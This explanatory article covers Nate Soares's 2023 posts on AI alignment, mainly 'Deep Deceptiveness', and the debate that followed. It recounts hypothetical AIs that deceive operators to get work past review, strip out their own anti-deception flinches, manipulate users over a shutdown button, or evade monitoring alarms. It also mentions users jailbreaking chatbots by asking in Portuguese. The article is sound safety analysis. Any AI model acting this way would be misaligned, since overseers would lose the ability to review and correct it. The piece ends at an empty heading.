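# Nate Soares's early-2023 posts on why AI alignment is hard, including "Deep Deceptiveness"

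## Soares, MIRI and the posts of early 2023

Between January and March 2023, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a group of short posts on why he expects advanced AI to be hard to control. In the best known, *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he argues that an AI could come to deceive its operators through ordinary problem-solving. Most of the posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many researchers in the field discuss their work. They are informal, and Soares introduces several as points he keeps having to repeat or as attempts to clear up a misunderstanding.

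Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000. MIRI's *Our Team* lists him as the main author of most of its early technical agenda. MIRI's research helped establish AI alignment as a field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Malo Bourgon*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, is still very influential there. Soares became Executive Director in mid-2015, as Krakovna (2015) announced in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, and he still had that title when the posts came out, although a handover had already begun. In February 2023 MIRI started trying out Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, in the top job. It made the change official in June, when Soares became President.

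### Alignment and training

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers intend, including in situations that they did not foresee. The difficulty comes largely from how developers make these systems. A modern AI is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers choose a loss function, which is a formula that gives bad outputs a high score and good outputs a low one, and then use a procedure called gradient descent to bring the score down. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step is:

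θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

For a language model the loss at first measures how badly the network predicted the next fragment of a text.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward and penalty, usually relies on gradient descent too, but a person or a program supplies the score by rating the network's answers or actions. The update then makes highly rated behavior more likely and poorly rated behavior less likely. When people give the ratings, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described it as the company's main method for the language models it had released. OpenAI reported that people preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, which was trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to an ordinary model 100 times its size.

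Both methods shape a network through behavior that someone or something can score, and neither writes a goal into it. Developers cannot simply read what the system will pursue from its finished parameters.

### The labs' plans and MIRI's challenge

OpenAI's August 2022 plan had three parts: train AI on human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, and finally train AI to do alignment research. OpenAI reasoned that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could gradually become reviewers. One serious limitation OpenAI listed was that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned.

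Around the start of December 2022, MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded to OpenAI's plan on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability). He praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all, although Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it, and called on DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs. He also asked readers to write down their own objections to OpenAI's plan before the two men published any, to find out whether the field would spot the flaws without MIRI. When a reader asked for MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, the reply was that it did not have one. MIRI had given up hope in its main research of 2017 to 2020 because it was too slow.

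Two more statements followed in March 2023. On 7 March, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind published slides on the *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed. Their team was less confident than OpenAI that human feedback would work by default, and relied more on inspecting networks' internals and testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) a day later. Anthropic declined to bet on how hard alignment would be and described a range of research meant to be useful whether the problem turned out to be easy, hard or close to unsolvable. Soares did not find the problem he cared about in any of the three companies' documents, and he offered *Deep Deceptiveness* as a fragment of his answer to MIRI's own challenge.

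Yudkowsky had meanwhile taken the case to a wider public on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In the *Full Transcript* of the interview, he says ChatGPT itself poses zero danger. He fears a later system that is better than people at everything, including building AIs, and he expects such a system to kill everyone. The hosts had planned to discuss many other topics but dropped their agenda.

Both men's pessimism rests on a hypothesis that Soares published in 2022 under the name "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment will not. He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who understand genes and still use condoms. He thinks abilities carry over further because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think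 effectively, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

### The posts in order

- 30 January: *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* corrects a misreading of one of Soares's oldest claims. MIRI's blog has a copy from 2 February.
- February: "Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me" concerns debate among alignment researchers.
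- February: "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack" concerns how far extra researchers can speed up a solution.
- March: *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* reproduces Soares's notes on a draft by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with blunter versions added.
- March: *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers their disagreement over whether an AI could do important research safely.
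- 21 March: *Deep Deceptiveness* traces deception to general problem-solving.
- 22 March: *Truth and Advantage*, which MIRI (2023) put on its blog that day, treats the difficulty of keeping an AI from noticing and using convenient facts.

The posts were published in a different order than they were written. *Truth and Advantage* began months before its publication as Soares's notes on a draft by Karnofsky. Those notes led to a discussion that Karnofsky wrote up, and Soares was drafting *Deep Deceptiveness* at the same time. The three pieces are therefore closely related, and much of the thinking in them dates back to late 2022.

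### Aiming an AI at anything at all

Soares had long maintained that most of the alignment problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part. A mind has "aimable" cognition if it is built so that its developers can stably direct it at any goal they choose.

Soares expects the first minds that people make to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", a pile of makeshift routines with no separate goal among them. He says he did not mean, as some readers thought, that any practical AI will have a clean internal "goal slot", a component holding an objective that the rest of the system serves, which chance fills unless developers manage to put their own objective there. The 'spaghetti-code' system's eventual behavior would depend on reflection, in which it examines and revises its own aims and ways of thinking, and on how it happens to settle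 the conflicts it finds there. For example, training might leave an AI with a habit of finishing tasks quickly and a habit of asking permission first. Which habit gives way when the two conflict may depend on details that no developer chose.

On this view, even getting something close to a goal slot, and keeping it stable while the system reflects, would be a large achievement. Soares thinks developers are very unlikely to manage it if they use whatever method first produces a capable mind, rather than favoring methods that keep the mind legible and aimable.

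Soares does believe that a fully superintelligent AI will have resolved most of its internal conflicts and will behave as though it had one particular goal. He also guesses, with less confidence, that its internal design will be tidy by then. But this comes too late to help developers set the AI's goal, because it has no single slot for a goal early on, and once it is that capable it will not let anyone alter the goal it has.

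One reader doubted that greater intelligence brings clearer goals, since humans, the only general intelligence available for study, stay unsure of what they want. A reply in Soares's defense imagined an AI that sets out to make water and then discovers that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or the heavier kind, deuterium. It might decide to make only heavy water, or give nine tenths of its resources to heavy water and the rest to light. Either would be a clear goal. The system would be unstable if one part made heavy water, another made light water, and each undid the other's work. Both parts would gain from ending the conflict, so one would win or they would merge around a compromise. This is a fair reason to expect open internal conflict to shrink, but it does not fully address the reader's worry about a system that remains unsure what its goal was supposed to mean and therefore holds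 back from irreversible steps.

The diamond-maximizer problem, an older MIRI puzzle, asks how one would build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. It was meant to isolate the difficulty of aiming an AI at a goal. Diamond is easy to describe compared with human welfare, so the puzzle leaves an engineering question with hardly any moral one attached. Soares complains that people respond with training schemes that might, for all they know, make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thinks that caring would be just one more of the AI's many routines, and that producing it would shed little light on how to get a mind that cleanly pursues diamonds and keeps doing so after it has reflected.

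Soares says at the start that the post clarifies his view and does not argue for it, so it should not carry much weight as evidence. The first half of the view is easy to accept, because gradient descent reinforces whatever lowers the loss, tidy or not. The second half, that reflection will then take the system somewhere unpredictable, had little direct observational support in early 2023, when no AI had revised its own aims in the way he describes. He had conceded something similar about the sharp left turn, writing that most of the advance evidence he expected was already in and that people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay so until it was too late. He called this property of his model inconvenient, and it also leaves his critics with few tests that he would accept.

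### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In his post on stacking, Soares is pessimistic about how quickly people could develop the science of minds that aiming an AI may require. Researchers "stack", in his sense, when a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He sees little sign of this in alignment. He says each newcomer with enough vision to change the field's prospects sets off in a new direction. His examples are Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programs, he says, barely speed one another up. He thinks assistants and good support might double the pace of one such person. He had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

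He does not blame anyone for this. The space of possible approaches is vast, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those intuitions tend to point in different directions. Physics and mathematics often developed the same way. But this has an awkward consequence, which he illustrates with what he calls a crappy toy model. If every visionary's program succeeds after exactly 30 years of study, the answer arrives 30 years after the first one starts, however many others join. On this account, alignment needs serial time, meaning years of work that must happen one after another and that extra staff cannot replace.

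Commenters objected to the fixed 30 years. Several pointed out that nobody knows beforehand which path is short, so a young field does well to try many approaches and concentrate later. One used probabilities to make the point. Suppose the time each program needs is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, so that an unfinished program has the same chance of succeeding each year. The expected wait for the first success among n independent programs is then 30/n years. Four researchers working separately would therefore reach the first success in 7.5 years on average, exactly as if their work had stacked.

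The calculation is right, but it assumes that a program can succeed almost at once. Another commenter noted that Soares's point holds if every path has a minimum length. If that minimum is m years and the average stays at 30, the expected wait with n programs is m + (30 − m)/n. With a minimum of 20 years, four programs reduce the wait only to 22.5 years, and even a thousand cannot reduce it below 20. The dispute therefore depends largely on the size of m, and neither side offered evidence for a value. One reader sided with Soares and thought new fields usually take 30 or 40 years to mature. Another argued that machine learning advances by experiment and does not need decades of work on concepts, which would make m small.

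One commenter also objected to the premise, observing that academic journals make people build on earlier work, whereas LessWrong rewards fresh formulations of old ideas. If that is right, some of the failure to stack is a habit of one community and could change. Others thought that even failed programs help, because they teach people about the problem and let the next person start closer to a solution. Soares had partly allowed for this when he remarked that some solutions may be visible only to people who grew up with the failures of an earlier generation. But that kind of help takes a generation to arrive, so it does little for anyone who needs a solution sooner.

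OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research faster than people can is the obvious way around a shortage of serial time. Soares rejected it in his notes to Altman because he thought it basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned. He added that if AI capabilities stopped advancing that day, people would still have many years' worth of alignment work to do.

### Debate as a way forward

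In "Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me", Soares did not think that long efforts to talk through the field's old disputes were a good use of researchers' time. This fits the post on stacking. If leading researchers start from intuitions that others do not share and still make progress, then getting them to agree is not easy, and their lack of agreement is not obviously what is slowing the field.

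After Soares commented on drafts of Karnofsky's blog series in late 2022, the two argued at length over Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised together until both were reasonably happy with it. The discussion did little to bring them to agreement. Karnofsky changed his views somewhat but still thought the danger much less likely than Soares did. They did produce a list of shared premises, a worked example to disagree about, and some idea of which future observations might change either of their minds. Few disputes in the field had been set out so clearly, and this mostly benefited people who had not taken part.

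Soares got less from Altman. He had hoped his comments would start a back-and-forth, but he judged that Altman had softened some sentences to make room for other views without engaging much with the arguments. In response, he published the comments in blunter form. He did not expect Altman to give way at once, but he thought they were more likely to converge over time if Altman understood his claims and felt free to push back on them.

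## The argument that deception comes from general problem-solving

Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* after talking with researchers at large AI labs who thought there was a decent chance that developers could "just train AI to not be deceptive". Developers would give a network a worse score whenever it misled someone, and perhaps also whenever its internal activity looked like the start of a plan to mislead. Soares regards deception as one example of a wider difficulty with training against bad behavior, and he warns readers not to mistake it for his main worry.

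Soares begins by setting aside two obstacles already known in the field. Developers may lack the tools to recognize the beginnings of deception inside a network, and so can penalize only the lies they catch in its output. If they have such tools and train against what the tools detect, they may teach the network to think in ways the tools miss. Researchers still design experiments to avoid this second problem. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint work with OpenAI in which the reinforcement learning scored only a model's actions, not its written reasoning, because scoring the reasoning could teach the model to trick the grader. An earlier training step did put some pressure on the reasoning.

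Soares accepts that both obstacles are real. He thinks a deeper one would remain even if an AI had learned to shut down its own deceptive thoughts, and he tells a story about such an AI.

### The wetlab story

The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step toward technology for enhancing human brains. It sends instructions to a wetlab, a biology lab that people run. Its training has given it flinches, which stop a line of thought when it matches a learned pattern for deception or for the thoughts that usually lead to it. The AI's immediate goal is to get a batch of experiments run.

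The batch has grown very long, so the AI checks what might go wrong. It uses a general thought-pattern that has recently worked well: simplify a plan and look for flaws in the simple version. This leads it to notice in its records that longer instructions make the lab slower to start, and that the delay grows faster than the length. Extrapolating, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that this batch will lock up the lab for 200 years.

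The operators read the long instructions before they let the lab act on them, and they often reject them. The AI doesn't remember any rejected batches, because its developers kept interruptions out of its memory and training so that it would not learn to resist them. It therefore has no evidence that a rejection is a minor event, and its training has made it very cautious about accidents that tie up a lot of resources. It also can't consider that people might be reviewing its work, because that thought is close enough to deception that the AI flinches away from it.

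The AI can still treat the delay as a technical fault. It tries to compress the instructions. It also looks for the kinds of instruction that cause delays, and finds that novelty matters as well as length. Delays also correlate with the style of question the operators ask that day. The next thoughts would be about the operators, so the flinches cut them off. A monitoring process registers only that a promising inquiry has stalled, so it restarts the inquiry, which stalls again.

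The monitoring process then tries a related thought-pattern, which is to restate the problem in an abstract form, solve it there and apply the solution to the original problem. It turns the situation into a graph, a network of points and weighted links with a goal to reach, as the AI has done before for strategy games and traffic routing. Some points stand for the operators, and the weights reflect how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search returns a plan that gets the batch past the operators by careful timing. The AI doesn't flinch away from the plan, because it never learned to recognize deception in graphs. Each step was ordinary troubleshooting, but an outside observer would say the AI had deceived its operators.

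As Soares continues the story, the monitoring process translates the solution back into the language of the lab to find out what knowledge the stalled inquiry had lacked, and finds that it had lacked none. This surprise leads the AI to examine its own thinking. It finds that thoughts on certain topics fail to run normally and starts repairing what looks like a malfunction, which could remove the flinches.

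In a footnote, he gives a starker case, in which an AI decides it is not clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Leaving the flinches out of the new AI is not itself deceptive, so it might not trigger the first AI's flinches.

Soares calls the story implausible and overly specific. He expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and much harder to read. But he thinks that an AI able to solve such problems must organize its thinking in some way, and that any set of tools flexible enough for the work will have some other weakness. The story therefore shows that a certain mechanism is possible, but he needs a general argument to show that every capable AI would contain a version of it.

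### The premises

Soares does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to five premises:

1. It is a fact about the world, and not a quirk of the AI, that deceiving its operators would serve many of an AI's local objectives.
2. Capable minds find useful facts and act on them.
3. Flinches bind only to the representations, or ways of describing a problem, on which training formed them.
4. General thought-patterns keep producing new representations.
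5. Developers cannot block those thought-patterns without crippling the AI.

If all five hold, an AI that has learned to avoid deception will probably end up deceiving people anyway as it becomes more capable.

The wetlab story illustrates how an AI could restate a problem during routine work, and how the new version could then fail to trigger its flinches (premises 3 and 4). It also gives a reason for premise 5, because teaching the AI to flinch from deception-like patterns in graphs might make it worse at strategy games and network routing. Developers might avoid this by letting the AI translate problems freely and inspecting the results, but that only helps if the inspectors can recognize a deceptive plan once it looks like ordinary scheduling.

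Soares assumes the first two premises in his story. He gives the AI a task that human review slows down, and only the flinches discourage it from getting around the review. An AI that wanted its operators to understand and approve its actions would have a different local objective, and his critics doubt that such an AI is as hard to produce as he thinks.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. The AI in the story writes the operators' checking habits into its graph, so it has the information it needs to recognize that the plan would deceive them. Soares stipulates that its learned pattern for deception does not carry over into the new format. Training might produce a pattern that narrow, but it might instead produce a broader concept that still applies there.

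### Why training would give little warning

Soares argues that deception can appear abruptly even though gradient descent changes a network in small steps. The habit of restating problems develops gradually across many tasks, none of which involve deceiving anyone. Once the habit is fully formed, the AI can apply it to its operators in a single step, so there may never have been a slightly deceptive version for developers to penalize.

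Suppose a deception requires five skills and the AI applies each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then succeeds with probability p⁵, which is about 3% when p is 0.5, 59% when p is 0.9 and 95% when p is 0.99. Steady progress in harmless-looking skills could therefore produce a late, steep rise in successful deception. But even at a 3% success rate, developers who monitored millions of runs could expect to see early cases if they knew what to look for.

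Soares partly agrees. In *Truth and Advantage*, he expects labs will be able to show an AI learning a technique in one domain and using it to discover facts in another, and guesses that ChatGPT could already do this. But he worries that seeing the problem in advance will not help much, because the ability that causes it is the same one that makes the AI useful.

Soares considers honesty in early systems weak evidence of lasting honesty for a similar reason. An early AI may have only simple impulses toward deception, which training can remove, so it would look honest whether or not its honesty was going to last. If an early AI had a 95% chance of passing an honesty test when its honesty would last and a 90% chance when it would not, passing would multiply the odds of lasting honesty by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

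Soares compares this with people who would refuse to stab 100 civilians in a line but would drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands. *Truth and Advantage* uses the example of Paul Tibbets, the pilot who bombed Hiroshima. Soares imagines observers watching the young Tibbets nurse a sparrow back to health and concluding that he would never commit a murder. The comparison is imperfect because Tibbets was carrying out an order in wartime and may have decided after careful thought that the bombing was right, whereas the AI in the wetlab story never considers whether to deceive anyone.

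The argument also implies that honesty should count as stronger evidence in later systems. If an AI can already restate problems freely and often meets situations where deception would help it, its continued honesty is harder to explain by a lack of ability.

### From noticing truths to exploiting advantages

*Truth and Advantage* illustrates the problem with an AI whose developers want to keep it from learning that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI is weak, because they can feed it the writings of people who think the Earth is flat. It becomes difficult once the AI can reason from indirect clues, as Eratosthenes did in the third century BC.

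At noon on the summer solstice the sun stood directly overhead at Syene, in southern Egypt. At Alexandria, about 5,000 stadia to the north, shadows showed it about 7.2° away from overhead. If the sun is so distant that its rays arrive parallel, this is also the angle between the two cities measured from the Earth's center. Since 7.2° is a fiftieth of a full circle, the distance between them is a fiftieth of the way around:

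circumference = (360 / 7.2) × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia

Historians disagree about the length of a stadion, but common estimates put his result within about a sixth of the true figure of 40,000 kilometers.

Developers could try to defend the flat-Earth account by claiming that the sun is small and about 39,600 stadia above Syene. This fits the same two measurements, because 5,000 / tan 7.2° is about 39,600. But at a point 25,000 stadia north of Syene, that sun would appear about 32.3° from overhead, while a round Earth gives 36°. A third measurement there would expose the false account, so the developers would need to falsify it as well. Soares argues that truths are interwoven in this way, so anyone maintaining a lie has to deal with all the other facts that bear on it. The developers also can't forbid trigonometry, because the AI needs it for its work.

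Soares claims that if an AI has general tools for finding what helps it reach its objectives, blocking one route to a useful fact leaves others open. In his view, an AI trained to flinch away from deceptive thoughts will sooner or later view the problem abstractly enough to avoid the flinches. He says he makes this claim "without much defense".

An AI that makes good predictions has to deal with a false belief because the belief conflicts with observations, but no observation conflicts with a reluctance to deceive. Such a reluctance may slow a task down, but an AI has reason to remove it only if it cares more about the task than about being honest. The analogy between false beliefs and reluctance to deceive therefore works best when the reluctance is a mere flinch, which an AI might well treat as a fault in its own machinery, and is weaker when the reluctance is a desire the AI endorses.

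### The ways out

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares allows for two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose objectives deception would not serve, so that however hard it thought about deceiving them, it would correctly conclude that it should not. Alternatively, they could ensure that the AI never combines its thought-patterns in a way that lets it notice and exploit the advantage of deception. *Truth and Advantage* divides this second task in two, so that developers must either keep the AI from noticing the advantage or keep it from acting on it.

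Soares thinks that building an AI whose goals would not be served by deception is as hard as solving alignment in full, since it requires both the ability to direct the AI's thinking and a goal that is safe to pursue without limit. He mentions an AI that would carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, but he calls this implausibly difficult and says nobody should attempt it on a first try.

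To keep an AI from noticing the advantage of deception, developers would have to know which thought-patterns it has and how it is combining them. Soares suggests that they would probably need to approve in advance the domains it may think about, and to have the system flag any new combination of ideas that sharply increased its predicted chance of success. A large staff who understood AI psychology would then have to review the flags. By contrast, he describes what he has heard from the labs as adding a penalty to the loss function and hoping for the best.

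An AI that knows a fact but never uses it would need a restraint that held every time it looked at the problem in a new way, and a job it could do without that fact. Soares complains that people who settle for an AI that never uses the roundness of the Earth tend to propose next that it put satellites into geosynchronous orbit. He allows for an exception if some task could make the world safer and still be narrow enough for an AI without general problem-solving ability.

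### Mark Xu's comments

Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), commented on a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness*, and Soares paraphrased the exchange in a footnote. Xu thought that most people who hoped to train honest AI had a better plan than penalizing deceptive behavior, which was to train the AI to report faithfully on its own internal workings. He thought they would find a story about that kind of training more convincing. He also saw the wetlab story as a case of an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC was already considering.

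Soares replied that he was less optimistic than Xu about what labs would do, because he had met researchers at major labs who thought penalizing deception might simply work. He said the post was not a critique of ARC's research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. He thought people would learn something about his own problem from a solution that covered even the worst case. But he rejected Xu's diagnosis. He thought an AI may understand its internals perfectly well and not care about reporting them, and that shallow training in honest reporting, like flinches, would fail to keep up with the AI's abilities. He conceded that a story about faithful reporting would be more persuasive to some readers, though he was not sure he would write one.

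Xu then asked why the AI's nearest way around its flinches would be a translation into graphs "rather than something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question and left it open. If mundane detours exist, deception is easier than the story suggests, but an AI would also be likely to find them during training, when developers could notice them and broaden its flinches. Soares's argument therefore depends on a detour that is rare enough to be missing from training but still easy enough for the AI to find later.

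Soares adds that he has not checked how his use of "deception" relates to "deceptive alignment", and he asks readers not to assume the two mean the same thing. Deceptive alignment usually refers to an AI that behaves well in training to protect a different goal that it means to pursue later. The AI in the wetlab story has no such plan. Soares draws a similar distinction in *Truth and Advantage*, where he compares his problem with those in Karnofsky's draft, including one named after King Lear: people cannot easily tell how an AI will behave once it has power over them. Soares says that his AI gathers better tools for drawing conclusions until it reaches an inconvenient one, rather than lying in wait for the moment when nobody is watching.

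### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a story about an AI called Sable and its fictional developer, Galvanic. The video channel AI in Context made a film of the story and quotes the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with the film. Sable reasons mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Galvanic has trained it against escaping with about half a dozen methods, all of which worked on earlier models. As Sable accumulates thoughts about how to think, the content of its thinking moves away from the concepts those methods relied on, and an alarm that should go off does not. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this depiction because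 readers might otherwise attribute Sable's success to a cynical view of AI companies.

This version partly answers Xu's question, because the safeguards fail as the AI's concepts gradually change, and the AI needs no special graph format. The book also gives the real example of chatbots that companies trained in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. This is good evidence that training can cover one form of a request and miss another. But the users did the translating, so it doesn't show that an AI would translate its own thoughts and so escape its training. AI in Context dropped both the number-based reasoning and the change of concepts, both for simplicity and to keep Sable closer to existing systems, which it thought might be dangerous enough in more capable versions.

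One reader objected on LessWrong that the book assumes its conclusion by calling safeguards shallow and abilities deep. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a page of the book's online supplement, makes the distinction more concrete by counting a belief as deep if the AI's ordinary reasoning would produce it again after someone removed it. For example, a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would soon rediscover it. Even a person whose brain could no longer form that conclusion might notice that something was blocking it, which is also the second point of the wetlab story.

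The supplement also supplies some of the defense that *Truth and Advantage* lacked. An AI that succeeds at unfamiliar tasks must have general machinery for spotting obstacles and getting around them. The same machinery that lets it cut an unnecessary middleman out of a delivery network could also let it get around human overseers who were slowing a task down. This makes it plausible that the ability to evade oversight comes with general competence. Whether the AI would use that ability still depends on whether it treats the overseers as an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to AI built with anything like current tools, and assume that a far-future civilization with a deep understanding of minds could do better.

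*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page of the supplement, uses a toy problem to show how hard it is to remove an AI's incentive to resist human control. An AI ranks outcomes by a score U₁, which rewards following instructions, until someone presses a button. From then on it should use U₂, which rewards shutting down cleanly. An AI that maximizes U₁ will try to prevent the press, because shutting down lowers its score. Suppose its developers instead give it a combined score V, equal to U₁ if the button is never pressed and to U₂ if it is. If the AI expects 10 points under U₁ and 12 under U₂, it now gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening the user. The developers can rescale the scores so that it expects 10 either way, but if a setback then cuts its prospects under U₁ to 6, it again has an incentive to get the button pressed, this time for a gain of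 4 points.

Mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, worked on the problem at MIRI workshops, but nobody found a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the world has put very little effort into the problem compared with, say, string theory. They acknowledge that real AI systems will not have tidy scores that programmers can set, but they doubt that this added complexity would make the problem easier.

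## Can training make an AI want to be honest?

The AI in the wetlab story wants to finish its experiments, and only reflexive flinches keep it from deceiving anyone. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety, focusing on how brains learn, objected in the comments on *Deep Deceptiveness* that this setup doomed the example, because all of the AI's reasoning and planning serves the project rather than honesty. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get past its reflexes under those conditions.

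Soares asked readers to imagine an AI that also has a desire to be honest that it endorses, about as strong as its desire to finish the project. This AI would look for subtle ways its plans might be deceptive, and would be glad to catch them early. It would put the same ingenuity into explaining itself clearly to its supervisors. Deceiving them might still speed up the experiments, but it would no longer serve the AI's aims as a whole.

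Byrnes did not claim to know how to produce such a desire. Developers could penalize an AI for acting from a deceptive motive and reward it for acting from a helpful one, but he was unsure whether the AI would endorse the motive they had rewarded. Most people find ice cream rewarding, for example, but while some are happy to like it, others see their craving as an urge to fight. When a commenter pressed him, he called this approach a "really crap plan" and leaned toward thinking it would probably fail, disagreeing only that it would definitely fail.

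### Two desires in one agent

A commenter who defended a view close to Soares's thought that an AI would probably treat its flinches as obstacles to its main goal. Byrnes replied that two desires can compete without one destroying the other, and gave the example of an agent that maximizes log(A) + log(B). Let A be its progress on the project and B its honesty, and suppose that each unit of either costs one unit of effort from a budget of 100. Then B = 100 − A, and the agent does best where the slope of its score is zero:

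1/A − 1/(100 − A) = 0, so A = B = 50

The agent splits its effort evenly and has no reason to delete either desire. If it made itself care only about the project, B would fall toward zero, and log(B) would fall without limit. By its present standards, that is about the worst thing it could do. So an agent can reflect on two competing desires and keep both.

This result depends on the logarithm, which makes each additional unit of progress worth less than the one before. An agent that maximized 2A + B would spend its whole budget on the project and lose nothing by giving up its desire for honesty. The example also doesn't show whether training would produce a desire for honesty.

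Even the stable agent is less honest than its operators would probably like. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the original quantities, so the agent in effect maximizes A × B. At 50 units of each, the product is 2,500. If a lie would triple its progress to 150 and halve its honesty to 25, the product would rise to 3,750, so the agent lies. Operators presumably want the AI to treat honesty more like a rule than like a good it can trade away.

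Another commenter found an AI with strong convictions about being helpful more frightening than one without them, because if someone asked it to stop, it might answer that it had thought the matter over and disagreed. Byrnes replied that any desire that an AI endorses creates this problem unless it includes a desire to accept correction. An awkward consequence is that an AI might accept changes to its desire for correction only if its developers had already got that desire right, which Byrnes thought was partly true but too simple.

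### How a penalty might become a desire

Byrnes's main opponent asked him for a story, as concrete as Soares's, in which penalties do turn into an endorsed desire. Byrnes gave the example of a hot stove. Someone touches the stove, gets burned, and finds the thought of touching it unpleasant. Their brain has also learned that wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too. The person now has a desire about their own desires. By the same process, the thought of wanting to keep away from the stove becomes attractive.

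The opponent answered that, unlike deception, touching a stove is a single, easily recognized act. A penalty for deception applies to whatever crude signs of it the developers managed to put into the reward. To get from those signs to a real desire for honesty, the AI would have to notice that something was blocking certain thoughts, investigate, and work out what the blocks were for. The AI in the wetlab story begins the same investigation, and the opponent expected the same result, with the AI removing the blocks that hinder its project.

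Byrnes saw the situation as symmetrical. Honesty and the project get in each other's way, so which one wins should depend on accidents such as which desire is stronger or formed first. His opponent thought the project had a systematic advantage, because "invent this" specifies one concrete result while "do not deceive" rules out a huge and irregular class of acts. In practice, the reward would also be mostly a score for progress on the project, with some penalties attached. The AI would develop strategies for the project and reflexes for everything else, and the strategies would be much more likely to survive once it started to examine itself.

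A third commenter asked why a category's irregular shape should matter so much, since more training data might make up for it. The opponent replied that if each of n situations either counts as deception or does not, there are 2ⁿ possible categories. Each labeled example rules out half of those remaining, so with 100 situations and 60 labels, 2⁴⁰ are left, or about a trillion. A learner can get the unlabeled cases right only if it already leans toward the intended category, and the opponent doubted that "deception" was natural enough for that.

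But as the third commenter noted, the same count would rule out machine learning altogether. Language models learned to write poetry even though nobody can define it precisely either. The opponent replied that poetry came as a by-product of learning to predict text, and that a mistake about what counts as a poem harms nobody. A model might recognize the clear cases of deception and still misjudge the borderline ones, which is where a very capable AI would act. Ten times as much honesty training would not help if it all came from the same narrow range of situations.

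The third commenter seems right about learning the concept. A language model is trained on countless stories, court cases and arguments that involve deception before anyone trains it to be honest, so it doesn't have to learn the concept from penalties. The opponent's better point was that understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and that an AI may reach the understanding only after training has formed its drives. Pretraining on text weakens that point too, because the understanding now comes before most of the reward training, but training still has to connect the concept to what the AI wants.

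Byrnes conceded that a penalty for deceiving is also a penalty for getting caught, and that an AI could learn to avoid either one. He also found it plausible that rewards produce desires the AI endorses more readily than punishments do. If an AI finds deception unpleasant to think about, it may avoid checking whether its plans are deceptive, much as people avoid looking for evidence that they are wrong. He suggested rewarding an AI for acting well instead of punishing it for deceiving. He thought it would be better still to find the AI's concept of itself inside the network and adjust its desires directly, but he had no plan for doing that.

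Timing was another problem. One commenter argued that an AI must be fairly capable, coherent and aware of its situation before it can hold a lasting desire that it endorses, and that these same properties make it dangerous. Byrnes thought that developers could contain an immature AI much more easily than a superintelligent one, and that ordinary habits and aversions might keep its behavior acceptable until it could reflect. The commenter expected trouble at that moment, when the AI first considered what its trained desires implied.

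Humans are some evidence that reflection need not destroy a commitment to honesty. But dxu, in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, was not convinced that humans stay "aligned under reflection" in the relevant sense, because there are many ways to reflect and some lead people to do crazy things. The reply was that this is much like worrying about the values of our distant descendants, who will also have done a lot of reflecting. That comparison helps in judging the size of the danger, but it assumes that the AI starts out about as close to our values as our descendants do.

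### An aversion that covers its own loopholes

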